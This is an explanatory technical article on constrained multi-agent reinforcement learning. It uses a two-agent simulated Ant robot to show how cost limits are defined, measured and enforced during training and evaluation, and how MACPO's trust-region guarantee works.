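# Whether constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning policies satisfy their cost limits in training and evaluation

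## What does it mean for a team of learning agents to have a cost limit?

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, the environment returns a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the program so that high-reward behaviour becomes more likely. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several such programs, called agents, in a shared environment. In the constrained version, the environment also returns a cost, a number that measures behaviour the designers want to keep rare. The team has to earn as much reward as it can while keeping its cost at or below a set limit.

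### Learning from reward

The example throughout is the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. Its documentation page, Farama Foundation's *Ant*, describes it as 75 cm tall with eight motorised hinges, two in each leg. The *state* is a list of numbers giving the positions and velocities of its body parts. An *action* is a set of eight torques, one per hinge. The *policy* is the rule, in practice a neural network, that takes in the state and returns a probability for each possible action.

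After each action, the simulator advances by one step, 0.05 seconds by default, and calculates a *reward*, which is one point for keeping the torso at a normal height, plus the forward speed in metres per second, minus a penalty for large torques. An *episode* is one attempt, which lasts 1,000 steps, or 50 simulated seconds, unless the robot falls and ends it early.

Agents are trained to maximize the sum of their rewards over time, usually with a *discount factor* γ, a number just below 1 that shrinks later rewards: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used set of safety tests, sets γ to 0.99, so a point of reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 0.37 of a point now.

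### Why the cost has a limit of its own

An Ant that learns from reward alone runs as fast as it can. Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* makes speed a safety problem by assigning a cost of 1 to each step above a speed threshold and 0 to every other step. For single-agent robots, the threshold is half the top speed that a standard algorithm reached after a million steps, so reward and cost conflict by design. The episode cost is the sum of these costs over one episode, which equals the number of steps above the threshold.

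One could instead fold the cost into the reward and train on reward minus w times cost, but w sets how much reward each unit of cost takes away, not how much cost is allowed. Suppose the penalty is half a point per speeding step. Running at 3.5 metres per second instead of 2.5 earns an extra point per step, before the torque charge, so speeding still increases the total reward. With a penalty of two points, it no longer does. A designer who wants at most 25 speeding steps per episode cannot translate that limit directly into a value of w, and has to train, count the speeding steps, change w and train again. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue more generally that a penalty coefficient sets a trade-off but not the constraint level, and that each attempt to find a good coefficient takes a full training run. They add that in non-convex problems, the usual case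 in deep learning, the best solution of the penalised problem does not necessarily solve the constrained one.

*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) illustrates how sensitive results can be to the cost coefficient. Its agents fought a simulated StarCraft battle, eight units against eight, with a cost for each unit lost and a further cost for survivors if the enemy was still standing at the end. With the coefficient at 0, the team won 63% of battles at a mean cost of 5.28. At 1, it won 97% at a mean cost of 1.75. At 5, the agents learned to avoid combat, won no battles and incurred the full cost of 8. The experiment used only one map and three runs per setting, but no one could have predicted the collapse from the coefficient's value alone.

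Setting a cost limit also takes judgement, though the limit is at least in units the designer cares about. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) warn in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a limit of zero can severely harm task performance.

### The constrained Markov game

Most of this work uses a formal model called a constrained Markov game, which comes from *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021). At each step the environment is in some state s, and every agent i picks an action aⁱ from its own policy. Together, these actions form the joint action. The team receives one shared reward, which depends on the state and the joint action. Each agent i incurs its own cost, Cⁱ(s, aⁱ), and may incur several kinds. The environment then moves at random to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the joint action.

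Each cost has its limit. A joint policy is *feasible* if every expected cost is at or below its limit, and the task is to find the feasible joint policy with the highest expected reward. With a single team cost and a limit d, the problem for a 1,000-step episode reads:

maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c₉₉₉] ≤ d

E is the average over all episodes the policy could produce, so the cost of a single episode may exceed d. Shmueli and Shperberg state the constraint in this undiscounted form, while Gu, Kuba and colleagues discount the cost as well as the reward.

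Papers also differ in how they define the team's cost. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets each agent's cost depend on the joint action and sums the costs over agents. Shmueli and Shperberg take the mean. *Dual-Quadruped Collaborative Transportation in Narrow Environments via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from one shared cost for two robots carrying a load and then divides the team's budget between them. These choices can change whether a team satisfies its limit. If two agents each incur a cost of 20, the team meets a limit of 25 under the mean, which is 20, but exceeds it under the sum, which is 40.

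In the running example, one agent drives the four hinges of the front legs and another drives the four hinges of the back legs, a split described in the Farama Foundation's multi-agent documentation, also titled *Ant*. Both agents receive the same reward, and their episodes end together. Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Multi-Agent* applies the speed rule to such teams, with thresholds that its designers found by experiment for eight typical splits. The threshold for this split is 2.522. Each agent incurs a cost of 1 at every step in which the body moves faster than that, so the mean cost equals each agent's individual cost. The cost limit is the benchmark's default of 25, which allows speeding in 2.5% of the steps of a full episode.

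That is a strict limit for a robot built to run. When Ji and colleagues trained the same two-agent Ant with MAPPO, a common multi-agent algorithm that does not account for cost, it ended up with about 894 speeding steps per episode, roughly 36 times the limit.

During training, the algorithm has access to the whole team's data and typically uses them to fit a *critic*, a network that estimates future reward or cost from the full state. After training, each agent has to act on its own observation, which in the Ant consists of its own part of the body plus the position and velocity of the torso. Researchers call this arrangement centralised training with decentralised execution. Some methods relax it by letting agents exchange messages before they act.

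Shmueli and Shperberg tested agents that learned with messages but acted without them. On the two-agent Ant, mean cost rose only slightly, from 17.4 to 19.4. On the HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot, it rose from 16.6 to 64.4, above the limit of 25. However, the standard deviation over three runs was 103.8, so one high-cost run may account for the whole increase.

### Why a team is harder to constrain than one agent

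Gu, Kuba and colleagues use an example of two cars to explain why safe individual behaviour does not guarantee a safe team. The cars approach a junction without traffic lights, and neither driver knows about the other. Either car can cross safely alone, but it is dangerous for both to cross at once.

The same problem arises with the Ant's legs. Suppose the body reaches 2.3 metres per second when either the front or the back legs push hard and the others push gently, which incurs no cost. If both push hard, the body reaches 2.9, and every such step incurs a cost of 1. Whether a torque setting for the front legs is safe therefore depends on what the back legs are doing. Effects can also be delayed. In another of Gu and Kuba's traffic examples, a car that runs a red light may put nobody else at risk at that moment, but the traffic it disturbs can cause hazards soon afterwards.

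A shared cost also doesn't show which agent caused it. When the Ant speeds, both agents receive the same cost, even if one was pushing gently. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) describes three warehouse robots that carry one large payload past an obstacle. To clear it, one robot has to push sideways while the other two keep heading for the goal. Assigning all three an equal cost for a collision leads them all to change course, and the team gets stuck. *SafeDiSTL* instead calculates how strongly each robot's actions influenced the violation and divides the cost in proportion, without changing the team's total. With this method, the robots completed the transport task safely 1.6 to 5.1 times as often as with other constrained methods. The method requires a simulator that the algorithm can differentiate through, from the violation back to each action.

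When agents learn at the same time, updates that would each meet the cost limit alone may break it together. Suppose the Ant averages 20 speeding steps per episode and the limit is 25. The front and back agents each find an update that they estimate would raise the average to 24 if the other legs behaved as before. If both agents update, the Ant may cross the speed threshold in hundreds of steps, because neither estimate accounted for the other agent's stronger push.

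Gu, Kuba and colleagues express this as a bound on how much an agent's expected cost can rise in one update. The bound is the change that the agent can estimate from its own new policy, plus a term that adds up how far the policies of *all* agents have moved. The agent's own estimate is therefore reliable only while its teammates also move little, whereas a single agent in a fixed environment needs to limit only its own step.

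### Three moments at which to check

In training, the current policies act in the environment, the algorithm updates them from the collected data, and the cycle repeats, often for millions of *interactions* (joint steps of all agents). One complete training from its own random start is a *run*, and a state of the policy measured during a run is a *checkpoint*. Compliance with the limit can mean something different at each of three moments in this process.

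A team's cost can be compared with the limit of 25 in three ways. The first uses the cost of each training episode, which on a physical robot measures the speeding that actually happened. The second uses the expected cost of each updated policy. A single episode cannot show whether this is within the limit, because feasible and infeasible policies both produce some episodes above the limit and some below it. The third uses the average cost over a set of evaluation episodes, run with the policy frozen at the end of training. A team may meet the limit in evaluation after exceeding it for most of its training.

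Papers apply cost limits at different stages, so two papers can both report that a team met its constraint and mean different things. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) defines the goal as satisfying the constraints "during training and deployment". Gu, Kuba and colleagues prove that under an idealised version of their algorithm, every joint policy in the sequence of updates satisfies the constraints. *Co2PO* (2026), a method for agents that see only part of the environment, applies its expected cost budget at evaluation.

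The two-agent Ant shows how much this can matter. Shmueli and Shperberg trained it with their method, CA-MAMBA, which learns mostly inside a learned simulator, and recorded reward and cost at several checkpoints. Each figure is the mean of three runs, and each run's value is the mean over training episodes in the last 5,000 interactions, about five full-length episodes.

| Interactions | Mean reward | Mean episode cost (limit 25) |
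|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 836 | 0.0 |
| 500,000 | 1,086 | 6.8 |
| 700,000 | 1,614 | 53.1 |
| 800,000 | 1,794 | 82.9 |
| 900,000 | 1,838 | 32.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,836 | 17.4 |

Early on, the robot is too slow to break the rule. As it learns to run, cost climbs to more than three times the limit, then comes back down. The mean cost in the last row is below the limit of 25, but that row alone doesn't show the earlier violation. At least one of the three runs was also still over the limit at the end, because three non-negative numbers with a mean of 17.4 can have a standard deviation of 15.1 only if at least one of them is above 25.

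When the cost matters depends on where the agents train. In a simulator, speeding harms nobody, so only the final policy matters. Ji and colleagues expect more training to move into the real world, where the speeding in the 800,000-interaction row would cause accidents, or at least wear out motors.

Methods for enforcing a cost limit also act at different points. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers three families in its chapter on safety. Trust-region methods, such as Gu and Kuba's MACPO, bound how far one update may move the policies and search for updates whose estimated cost stays within the limit. Learned penalties subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward. They adjust that multiple, the Lagrange multiplier, during training, raising it while cost is over the limit and lowering it while cost is under. A shield checks each action just before the robot executes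 it and blocks or replaces any that a safety model predicts will cause a violation. Shmueli and Shperberg point out that a shield's guarantees are therefore only as reliable as that model.

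## Which number is compared with the limit?

A trained policy's cost varies between episodes because starting positions vary and the policy draws its actions at random. The same Ant may speed for 10 steps in one episode and 150 in the next. To compare the policy with a limit of 25, researchers must first reduce the costs of many episodes to one figure. They use several such figures, and a policy can meet the limit on one but far exceed it on another.

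### Six figures for the same 100 episodes

C is the episode cost, c₀ + c₁ + … + c₉₉₉, and d is the limit. Suppose the Ant runs 100 episodes, speeding for 10 steps in 90 of them and for 150 steps in the other 10, and that these proportions hold for the policy in the long run.

| Figure | Condition | Value for this Ant | Within the limit of 25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | E[C] ≤ d | 24 | Yes |
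| Violation rate | P(C > d) ≤ δ | 10% | Only if δ is 10% or more |
| Conditional value at risk, worst tenth | CVaR₀.₁(C) ≤ d | 150 | No |
| Almost-sure limit | P(C ≤ d) = 1 | 10 episodes in 100 above 25 | No |
| Peak cost of a step | cₜ ≤ m at every step t | 1 | Depends on m, a separate limit |
| Zero violation | cₜ = 0 at every step t | Speeding in every episode | No |

In a constrained Markov game, the limit applies to the expected cost. The mean cost is within the limit even though the ten bad episodes account for 15 of the 24 points.

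To limit the violation rate, which is also called a chance constraint, the designer must choose both a cost limit d and a tolerated probability δ of exceeding it. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a stricter variant that requires a robot to stay inside a set of safe states for the whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ. One step outside the set counts as a failure, so all 100 of the Ant's episodes would fail.

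Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the mean cost of the worst fraction α of episodes. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, define it as

CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1,

where F⁻¹(u) is the cost that a fraction u of episodes do not exceed. For 100 episodes and α = 0.1, this is the average of the ten highest costs. The notation varies: in *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (2025), α is the share of episodes outside the tail, so the worst tenth has α = 0.9. Unlike the violation rate, CVaR depends on how bad the bad episodes are. If the Ant's ten bad episodes cost 26 each instead of 150, the violation rate stays at 10% but CVaR drops from 150 to 26.

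An almost-sure limit requires every episode to stay within d, apart from events of probability zero. A peak limit applies to each step separately. It does little for the Ant, because a step costs either 0 or 1: a peak limit below 1 forbids speeding altogether, and a limit of 1 or more permits all of it. Peak limits are more useful for graded costs, such as the delay on a network link. (In *Co2PO*, "peak cost" means something else, the highest mean episode cost at any evaluated checkpoint.)

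"Zero violation" has two meanings. In robotics it usually means that no unsafe step ever happens. In learning theory, as in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it means that the expected cost stays within the limit throughout learning. That result relies on the learner being given one strictly safe policy at the start. An Ant that sped in every episode but kept its mean cost at 24 throughout training would have zero violation only in the second sense.

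Some of these conditions imply others. If every episode has a cost of at most 25, the worst tenth also averages at most 25. If the worst tenth averages at most 25, so does the whole set, and fewer than a tenth of episodes exceed the limit. But a mean within the limit barely constrains the violation rate. An Ant that speeds for 30 steps in 60 episodes and for 10 steps in the other 40 has a mean cost of 22 and a violation rate of 60%.

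A designer can still control the tail with a mean limit by making the limit much tighter. Costs are never negative, so the worst tenth of episodes cannot average more than ten times the overall mean. A mean limit of 2.5 therefore guarantees that the worst tenth averages at most 25 and that at most 10% of episodes exceed 25. But it also rules out an Ant that speeds for exactly 20 steps in every episode, even though that Ant never exceeds 25. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives bounds on the loss from using a tighter mean limit and finds a better trade-off between reward and safety when the algorithm constrains the probability directly.

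Real policies can have cost tails as heavy as the invented Ant's. Tetteh and Fleming trained single-agent robots with a cost limit of 25 and tested each final policy for 100 episodes. On PointGoal1, where a robot must reach a goal among hazards, the trust-region method CPO had a mean cost of 19, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. On PointPush1, the researchers' own method, OQ-SAC, had a mean of 20 and a worst-tenth average of 204. That is about ten times the mean, the maximum possible, so practically all of the cost came from one episode in ten.

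The results were different for the speed-limited robots. A single-agent Ant trained with a learned penalty had a mean cost of 2.9 and a worst-tenth cost of 6.1, so the mean alone would have correctly shown whether it met the limit. How misleading the mean is depends on the task and can't be determined from the mean alone.

### Discounted and undiscounted cost

Discounting changes the figure even when the agents behave the same way. Suppose three Ants each incur an episode cost of 25 over 1,000 steps, and the discount factor γ is 0.99.

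| When the cost arises | Episode cost | Discounted cost |
|---|---|---|
| In the first 25 steps | 25 | 22.2 |
| Evenly, 0.025 per step | 25 | 2.5 |
| In the last 25 steps | 25 | 0.001 |

The first value is (1 − 0.99²⁵)/0.01. The last is the same number multiplied by 0.99⁹⁷⁵, which is about 0.00006.

The theorem behind Gu and Kuba's MACPO bounds the discounted cost, while benchmarks such as Safety-Gymnasium report the plain sum, so a policy can meet the guaranteed bound while its reported cost exceeds the limit. For example, an Ant that stays below the speed threshold for its first 138 steps and then speeds for the remaining 862 has a discounted cost of 24.98, which satisfies a discounted limit of 25. Its episode cost is 862, about 34 times the limit.

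The pattern is plausible because a robot that starts from rest is slow at first. The cost-blind MAPPO Ant, with about 894 speeding steps per episode, would have a discounted cost of only about 34 if it ran full episodes and all its slow steps came at the start.

Rescaling the limit does not solve the problem, because the right factor depends on when the cost arises. To guarantee an episode cost of at most 25 regardless of timing, the discounted limit would have to be about 0.001, which would allow almost no speeding in the first two-thirds of the episode. However, a policy that meets an undiscounted limit also meets the same limit with discounting, because the discounted sum of non-negative costs is never larger than the plain sum.

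A limit of exactly zero removes the discrepancy. If costs are never negative and their discounted expectation is zero, practically every step of every episode has zero cost, so all the figures in the first table are zero too. *SB-TRPO* (2025) uses this equivalence to turn a ban on unsafe states into an ordinary constraint on expected discounted cost.

When the limit is not zero, the constrained cost and the reported cost are often defined differently. *Co2PO* states its constraint on discounted team cost but evaluates policies on undiscounted episode cost. Tetteh and Fleming report the same mismatch in the software they tested, which trains its value estimates on discounted targets. Shmueli and Shperberg avoid part of the mismatch because they adjust the penalty weight for their undiscounted limit using the measured cost of whole episodes, which they also report.

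A single-agent experiment in *SaFormer* (2023) suggests that whether a method passes can depend on whether costs are discounted. The experiment tested methods trained on recorded data from a running robot, first under a discounted cost limit of 400 and then under an undiscounted limit of 4,300. Every baseline failed the undiscounted test, while SaFormer, which takes the cost limit as an input, still performed well. The two limits may not have been equally strict, so discounting may not explain the whole difference in results.

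### Adding up over agents

Whether a team meets its cost limit also depends on how the agents' costs are combined. Suppose the limit is 25 and four agents have episode costs of 0, 0, 0 and 100. The team mean is 25, which meets the limit, but the sum is 100, which is four times the limit. If the limit applies to each agent separately, three agents comply and the fourth has a cost of four times its limit.

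When costs are averaged over the team, the fourth agent passes only because its three teammates incur no cost. Alone, it would exceed the limit of 25, but with seven such teammates it could incur a cost of 200 and still pass. A fixed limit on the team mean therefore becomes looser for any one agent as the team grows.

Averaging over both agents and episodes dilutes violations more than either average alone. If one of four agents violates its rule at all 1,000 steps in one episode out of ten, and there are no other costs, the team mean is 250 in that episode and 0 in the other nine. The expected team cost is therefore 25, so the policy satisfies a limit of 25.

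All of these conventions are in use. Shmueli and Shperberg limit the mean, which requires only one penalty weight, and they note that individual limits would need one per agent. In *SafeDiSTL*, the team shares one cost budget per episode. *Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Inverter-based Volt-VAR Control* (2020), a study of voltage control on power grids, sets a separate limit on each agent's expected discounted cost. A proof for one convention does not automatically cover another. For example, *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (2024) extends earlier trust-region bounds for individual constraints to joint ones.

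In the two-agent Ant task, both agents always receive the same cost, so the team mean equals each agent's cost. In tasks where each robot's cost depends on its own collisions, the team mean can be within the limit even when one robot exceeds it.

### Why most methods constrain the mean

Expected cost is popular largely because it is easy to learn. The expected future cost from a state equals the expected cost of the next step plus the expected future cost from the state that follows. Reward follows the same recursion, known as the Bellman equation, so an algorithm can train a cost critic the same way it trains a reward critic. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023) cites this simplicity as the advantage of limits on expected cost, but notes that such limits do not account for the worst cases.

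The other figures do not fit the recursion as neatly, because whether an episode will end above 25 depends on the cost already accumulated, which cannot be determined from the robot's position and velocity. An Ant that has sped for 24 steps and one that has not sped at all may be in identical physical states, but only the second can now speed for several steps without its cost exceeding 25. Gu and colleagues add in their review that optimising a percentile of the outcome is NP-hard in general, so no known efficient algorithm handles every case.

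*Sauté RL*, a single-agent method, deals with the missing information directly. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the unspent share of the budget to the state. It starts at z₀ = 1 and falls with every cost:

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − cₜ/d

With a limit of 25, each speeding step subtracts 0.04 from z, the fraction of the cost budget that remains. Once z is negative, the environment replaces the usual reward with a fixed penalty. The policy receives z as an input, so it can learn to slow down as the budget runs out. In theory, with an infinite penalty, an optimal policy that achieves a finite value meets the limit almost surely. Real training needs a finite penalty, and in the researchers' tests, very large penalties caused some episodes to exceed the limit again.

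In 2022, Sootla and colleagues tested this approach on simple tasks. They trained five runs per method to swing up a pendulum and tested each run's policy on 100 episodes. The Sauté versions of three standard algorithms stayed within the limit, while CPO and the learned-penalty methods each had some episodes above it. On a double pendulum, the average-based methods met their limits by learning policies that kept costs low from some starting positions and pursued the task at high cost from others. Whether an episode was safe therefore depended largely on its starting position.

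Newer results are less encouraging. Tetteh and Fleming tried four settings of the same idea of putting the budget in the state on PointGoal1. As the penalties grew stronger, reward fell towards zero, but the average cost in the worst tenth of episodes was still more than about 130, against a limit of 25.

Worst-case soft actor-critic, or WCSAC, constrains CVaR instead. Its critic estimates both the mean and the variance of future cost. According to *GIN* (2022), the original version then assumes the cost is normally distributed, so CVaR for the worst tenth is the mean plus about 1.75 standard deviations. This formula can underestimate CVaR. The Ant with 90 good and 10 bad episodes has a mean cost of 24 and a standard deviation of 42, so the formula gives 98, but the worst tenth averages 150. A later version of WCSAC learns the quantiles of the cost distribution rather than assuming it is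 normal.

A second weakness is that WCSAC sets its penalty weight from the critic's estimate of the risk. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) points out that the penalty stays too small if the critic underestimates the tail early in training. The method in that paper computes CVaR from the costs of completed episodes instead. In Tetteh and Fleming's tests, WCSAC kept the worst tenth within 25 on the HalfCheetah and Ant robots but not on the Walker2d or Hopper. A multi-agent version, WCMASAC, gives each agent its own CVaR limit, according to *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

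### Peak and average limits together

Some teams need a cap on the cost at every step as well as on the average cost. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2021), in *CMIX*, give the example of vehicles that receive data directly from a base station or through a neighbouring vehicle. Neither the delay for any vehicle nor the average delay across the network may exceed its limit.

CMIX reduces peak and average constraints to a single kind. When a step breaks a peak limit, the algorithm subtracts a large constant from the reward and from the signal used for each average constraint, so a peak violation also worsens the averages. It then turns the reward objective into another constraint, which requires expected reward to reach a target. All the constraints now have the same form, and the algorithm searches for the joint policy that maximizes the smallest safety margin among them. As it searches, it adapts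 the reward target to the reward the team is earning.

Liu and colleagues first tested two versions of CMIX in a small game where agents had to get past moving blockers to reach the bottom row of a grid. The peak limit banned trap cells, and the average limit capped the average cost per agent and step at 0.3. The version that uses a separate network for each constraint to combine the agents' value estimates met the average limit by the end of training, while the version with a single shared network ended slightly above it. Peak violations fell close to zero in both but did not reach it, as one would expect from a finite penalty, which discourages violations without ruling them out.

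In the vehicle problem, with 30 to 60 vehicles, both versions met the peak limit and kept average delay within its bound of 60. None of the baselines met the average limit. The discounting mismatch also occurs here, since the formal average constraints are discounted sums but Liu and colleagues plot a plain average per agent and step for the game. *DePAint* (2023) addresses the same two limits with a decentralised algorithm.

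### Zero violation as the target

*Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) applies the constraint at every step instead of to an average. Each agent i has a safety function hᵢ that is positive when the agent is unsafe, and the constraint is hᵢ ≤ 0 for every agent. For a drone, hᵢ could be the required clearance minus the distance to the nearest other drone.

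Turning this into a cost, max(h, 0), with a limit of zero and a learned penalty makes training unstable. The Lagrange multiplier falls only while the cost is below the limit, and this cost can't be below zero, so the multiplier can never fall. As it grows, it magnifies every update that involves an unsafe step.

Their method, Def-MARL, rewrites the problem in what optimisers call epigraph form. Let L be the total task loss, the negative of reward, and let z be an upper bound on it. The original problem is equivalent to finding the smallest z for which some joint policy satisfies both h ≤ 0 and L ≤ z. For any given z, the agents train to minimise

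max{ worst future h of any agent, L − z }

An update makes the team safer when the first term is larger and improves the task when the second is larger. Because z is subtracted rather than used as a multiplier, it does not inflate the updates.

The policy takes z as an input and is trained on many values of it. It behaves cautiously when z is large and ambitiously when z is small. In operation, each agent searches for the smallest z at which its own learned estimate still predicts safety. Zhang and colleagues prove that connected agents can solve the team's problem this way if they share their z values and all use the largest. In the experiments, the agents did not share their values, and this had little effect on the results.

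Def-MARL came close to zero violation in simulation but did not generally reach it. On six navigation tasks with three agents, the safety rate was between 97.9% and 99.0%. On one task, adding a safety margin to the learned estimate raised the rate from 93.4% to 98.6% with the standard margin and 100% with the largest. Task loss was about a quarter higher with the largest margin than with none. The most cautious penalty-based baselines were about as safe but performed much worse on the task.

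This safety rate is the share of agents that stay safe for a whole episode, not the share of episodes in which every agent stays safe. With three agents and a rate of 98%, between 2% and 6% of episodes contain an unsafe agent. The two shares can differ more in larger teams. Zhang and colleagues ran a policy trained with eight agents on a team of 512 and measured a safety rate of 99.5%. That is an average of two or three unsafe agents per episode, so almost every episode may have contained a violation.

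The hardware tests used small Crazyflie drones. In one task, drones flew through a narrow corridor to a set of goals, with 16 starting arrangements for a group of three drones and nine for a group of seven. In another, two drones had to keep a moving target in view, from 16 starting arrangements. Def-MARL completed every corridor flight and kept all drones safe in every test, although so few flights cannot rule out occasional failures. In the target task, a decentralised planner that predicted the other drones' motion kept the drones safe in only 43.75% of flights. Def-MARL's theoretical guarantee assumes perfectly learned values and policies, and the model behind it leaves out noise, disturbances and communication delays.

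### Which figure suits which harm

A limit on average cost suits harms that add up across episodes, where low-cost episodes can offset high-cost ones. If speeding wears down an Ant's motors, one episode with 40 speeding steps and another with 10 do about the same damage as two episodes with 25 each, so the maintenance bill depends on the mean. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) recommends limits on total cost for energy consumption and resource use, and limits on every step for avoiding accidents and damage.

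Energy can belong in either group, however. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates cumulative limits with an electric car that must reach a charger before its battery runs out, so the limit applies to the total energy used on each trip. Even if a fleet's average consumption is within battery capacity, some cars may run out of charge on the way. An almost-sure limit or a small violation rate would therefore suit the battery, while an expected-cost limit would suit the fleet's electricity bill.

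The case against averaging is stronger for collisions, because a safe episode does not undo a crash in another one. Sootla and colleagues give the example of landing a plane, where a success probability of 0.99 may not be enough. *SB-TRPO* objects to positive cost limits in general for safety-critical tasks. On this view, a limit such as 25 is a tuning setting that has ended up in the definition of the problem, when the actual requirement is that the robot never enters an unsafe state. This argument is persuasive for collisions but less so for the Ant, because the benchmark's designers chose the speed threshold themselves.

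There may be no useful policy that meets a strict limit. If a random disturbance can cause a collision whatever the robot does, no policy can meet an almost-sure limit, though a violation rate of 1% may be achievable. Even where a policy can meet the limit, training may not find one that still does the task. Tetteh and Fleming found that methods controlled the worst tenth only where safe, high-reward episodes were common. In one such test, OQ-SAC's HalfCheetah policy was safe in all 200 episodes and still earned a high reward. On the navigation task PointButton1, safe, high-reward episodes were rare, and no method they tested brought the worst tenth within 25.

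## Do constrained trust-region updates keep cost within the limit during training?

Constrained trust-region methods are designed to keep every policy during training within the cost limit, not only the final one. The theorem behind MACPO states that an idealised algorithm does this, but its proof has a gap, and the version researchers run drops most of the theorem's conditions. In experiments, these methods have often brought cost down to the limit and kept it nearby, but the theorem does not guarantee this result.

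### One agent: predicting cost before running the policy

The multi-agent methods build on Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a single-agent method introduced by Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017). CPO has to predict a new policy's cost before running it, using only episodes from the old policy. It bases this prediction on the *cost advantage* A(s, a), which is the expected discounted cost after taking action a in state s, minus the old policy's average expected cost from that state. For an Ant just below the speed threshold, a strong push has a positive cost advantage and a gentle push has a negative one.

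Let J be a policy's expected discounted cost. The change in J from an old policy to a new one is exactly

J(new) − J(old) = E[A(s, a)] / (1 − γ),

where A is the old policy's advantage and the average runs over the states and actions of the new policy. The algorithm can calculate how likely the new policy is to take each action, but it does not know which states the new policy will reach. CPO therefore averages over the states that the old policy visited. The result is the *surrogate cost*, a prediction of how much the expected cost will change. It is accurate for very small changes. After a larger change, the Ant may reach speeds and postures that are missing from the data.

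The trust region limits this error. CPO measures the distance between two policies by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when they choose every action with the same probability and grows as they move apart. If a policy draws one torque from a normal distribution with a fixed spread, a KL divergence of 0.01 corresponds to shifting the mean by about 14% of a standard deviation. Each update then solves this problem:

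maximise the surrogate reward, subject to J(old) + surrogate cost ≤ d and average KL divergence ≤ δ

The surrogate reward is the same kind of prediction for reward. Solving the problem exactly is impractical for a neural network with thousands of parameters, so CPO approximates the two surrogates as linear in the parameters and the KL divergence as quadratic. The resulting step may violate the original constraints, so a *line search* checks it against the recorded data and shrinks it until the estimated constraints hold. If the simplified problem has no solution, CPO takes a *recovery step*, which ignores reward and only reduces cost.

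Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on a simulated point robot, an Ant and a humanoid. In one task, the robots earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower zone. In another, they collected apples and had to avoid bombs. Each task was run five times with the point robot and ten times with the others. CPO kept the average constrained cost close to the limit, and almost exactly at it for the point robot. Achiam and colleagues call this approximate enforcement. In all but one task, they also added to the cost a learned estimate of the probability that the robot would soon enter an unsafe state. This safety margin made up for almost all of CPO's approximation error.

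### MACPO, step by step

Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation (MACPO) updates the agents one after another, each with a CPO-style step.

1. The current policies run in the simulator, and the algorithm records states, actions, rewards and costs.
2. A critic for the whole team estimates the reward advantage of each joint action. A separate cost critic for each agent estimates the cost advantage of that agent's own action.
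3. The algorithm draws a random order, say back legs first and front legs second.
4. It looks for the back-leg policy with the highest surrogate reward that meets two conditions. The current expected cost plus the surrogate cost must be within the limit, and the average KL divergence from the old policy must be at most δ.
5. A line search tries the full step and then smaller ones. It keeps the first that improves the surrogate reward and meets the cost condition on the recorded data.
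6. If the problem in step 4 has no solution, a recovery step reduces the surrogate cost instead.
7. The front legs go through steps 4 to 6, but with reward advantages that reflect the back legs' new policy. If the back legs are now twice as likely to produce a certain torque, recorded steps with that torque count double.

The reweighting in the last step works because the advantage of a joint action is exactly the sum of each agent's advantage given the actions of the agents before it. If every agent improves its own term, the total improves too. MACPO does not reweight the cost advantages in this way, which affects its guarantee.

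### The theorem and its proof

The guarantee rests on the bound on cost increases mentioned earlier, which Gu and colleagues call Lemma 4.3. For agent i it reads

Jⁱ(new) ≤ Jⁱ(old) + Lⁱ + νⁱ(D¹ + D² + … + Dⁿ), where νⁱ = 4γ max|Aⁱ| / (1 − γ)².

Lⁱ is agent i's surrogate cost, which depends only on its own new policy. Dʰ is the largest KL divergence between agent h's old and new policies in any state. max|Aⁱ| is the largest absolute cost advantage of any of agent i's actions in any state. The last term allows for error.

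Their Theorem 4.4 states that an idealised algorithm using this bound at every update never lowers reward from one joint policy to the next and always keeps every agent's expected discounted cost within its limit.

The proof lets an agent's cost rise by at most the gap between its current cost and its limit. Suppose both Ant agents have an expected discounted cost of 24 and a limit of 25, so each agent's cost can rise by at most 1. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a largest cost advantage of 1, ν is 4 × 0.99 / 0.0001 = 39,600.

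The back legs update first. Their update raises their surrogate cost by 0.5 and has a maximum KL divergence of 0.00001, which adds an error allowance of 0.396. This allowance counts against both agents' budgets, leaving 0.104 for the back legs and 0.604 for the front legs. The error allowance from the front legs' update will also count against both budgets, so their maximum KL divergence can be at most 0.104 / 39,600, or about 0.0000026. If they use all of it, they can still raise their own surrogate cost by 0.5. By the lemma, both agents' costs are then at most 25.

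Reward cannot fall, because the algorithm can always keep a feasible old policy and replaces it only if the new policy's guaranteed reward is at least as high.

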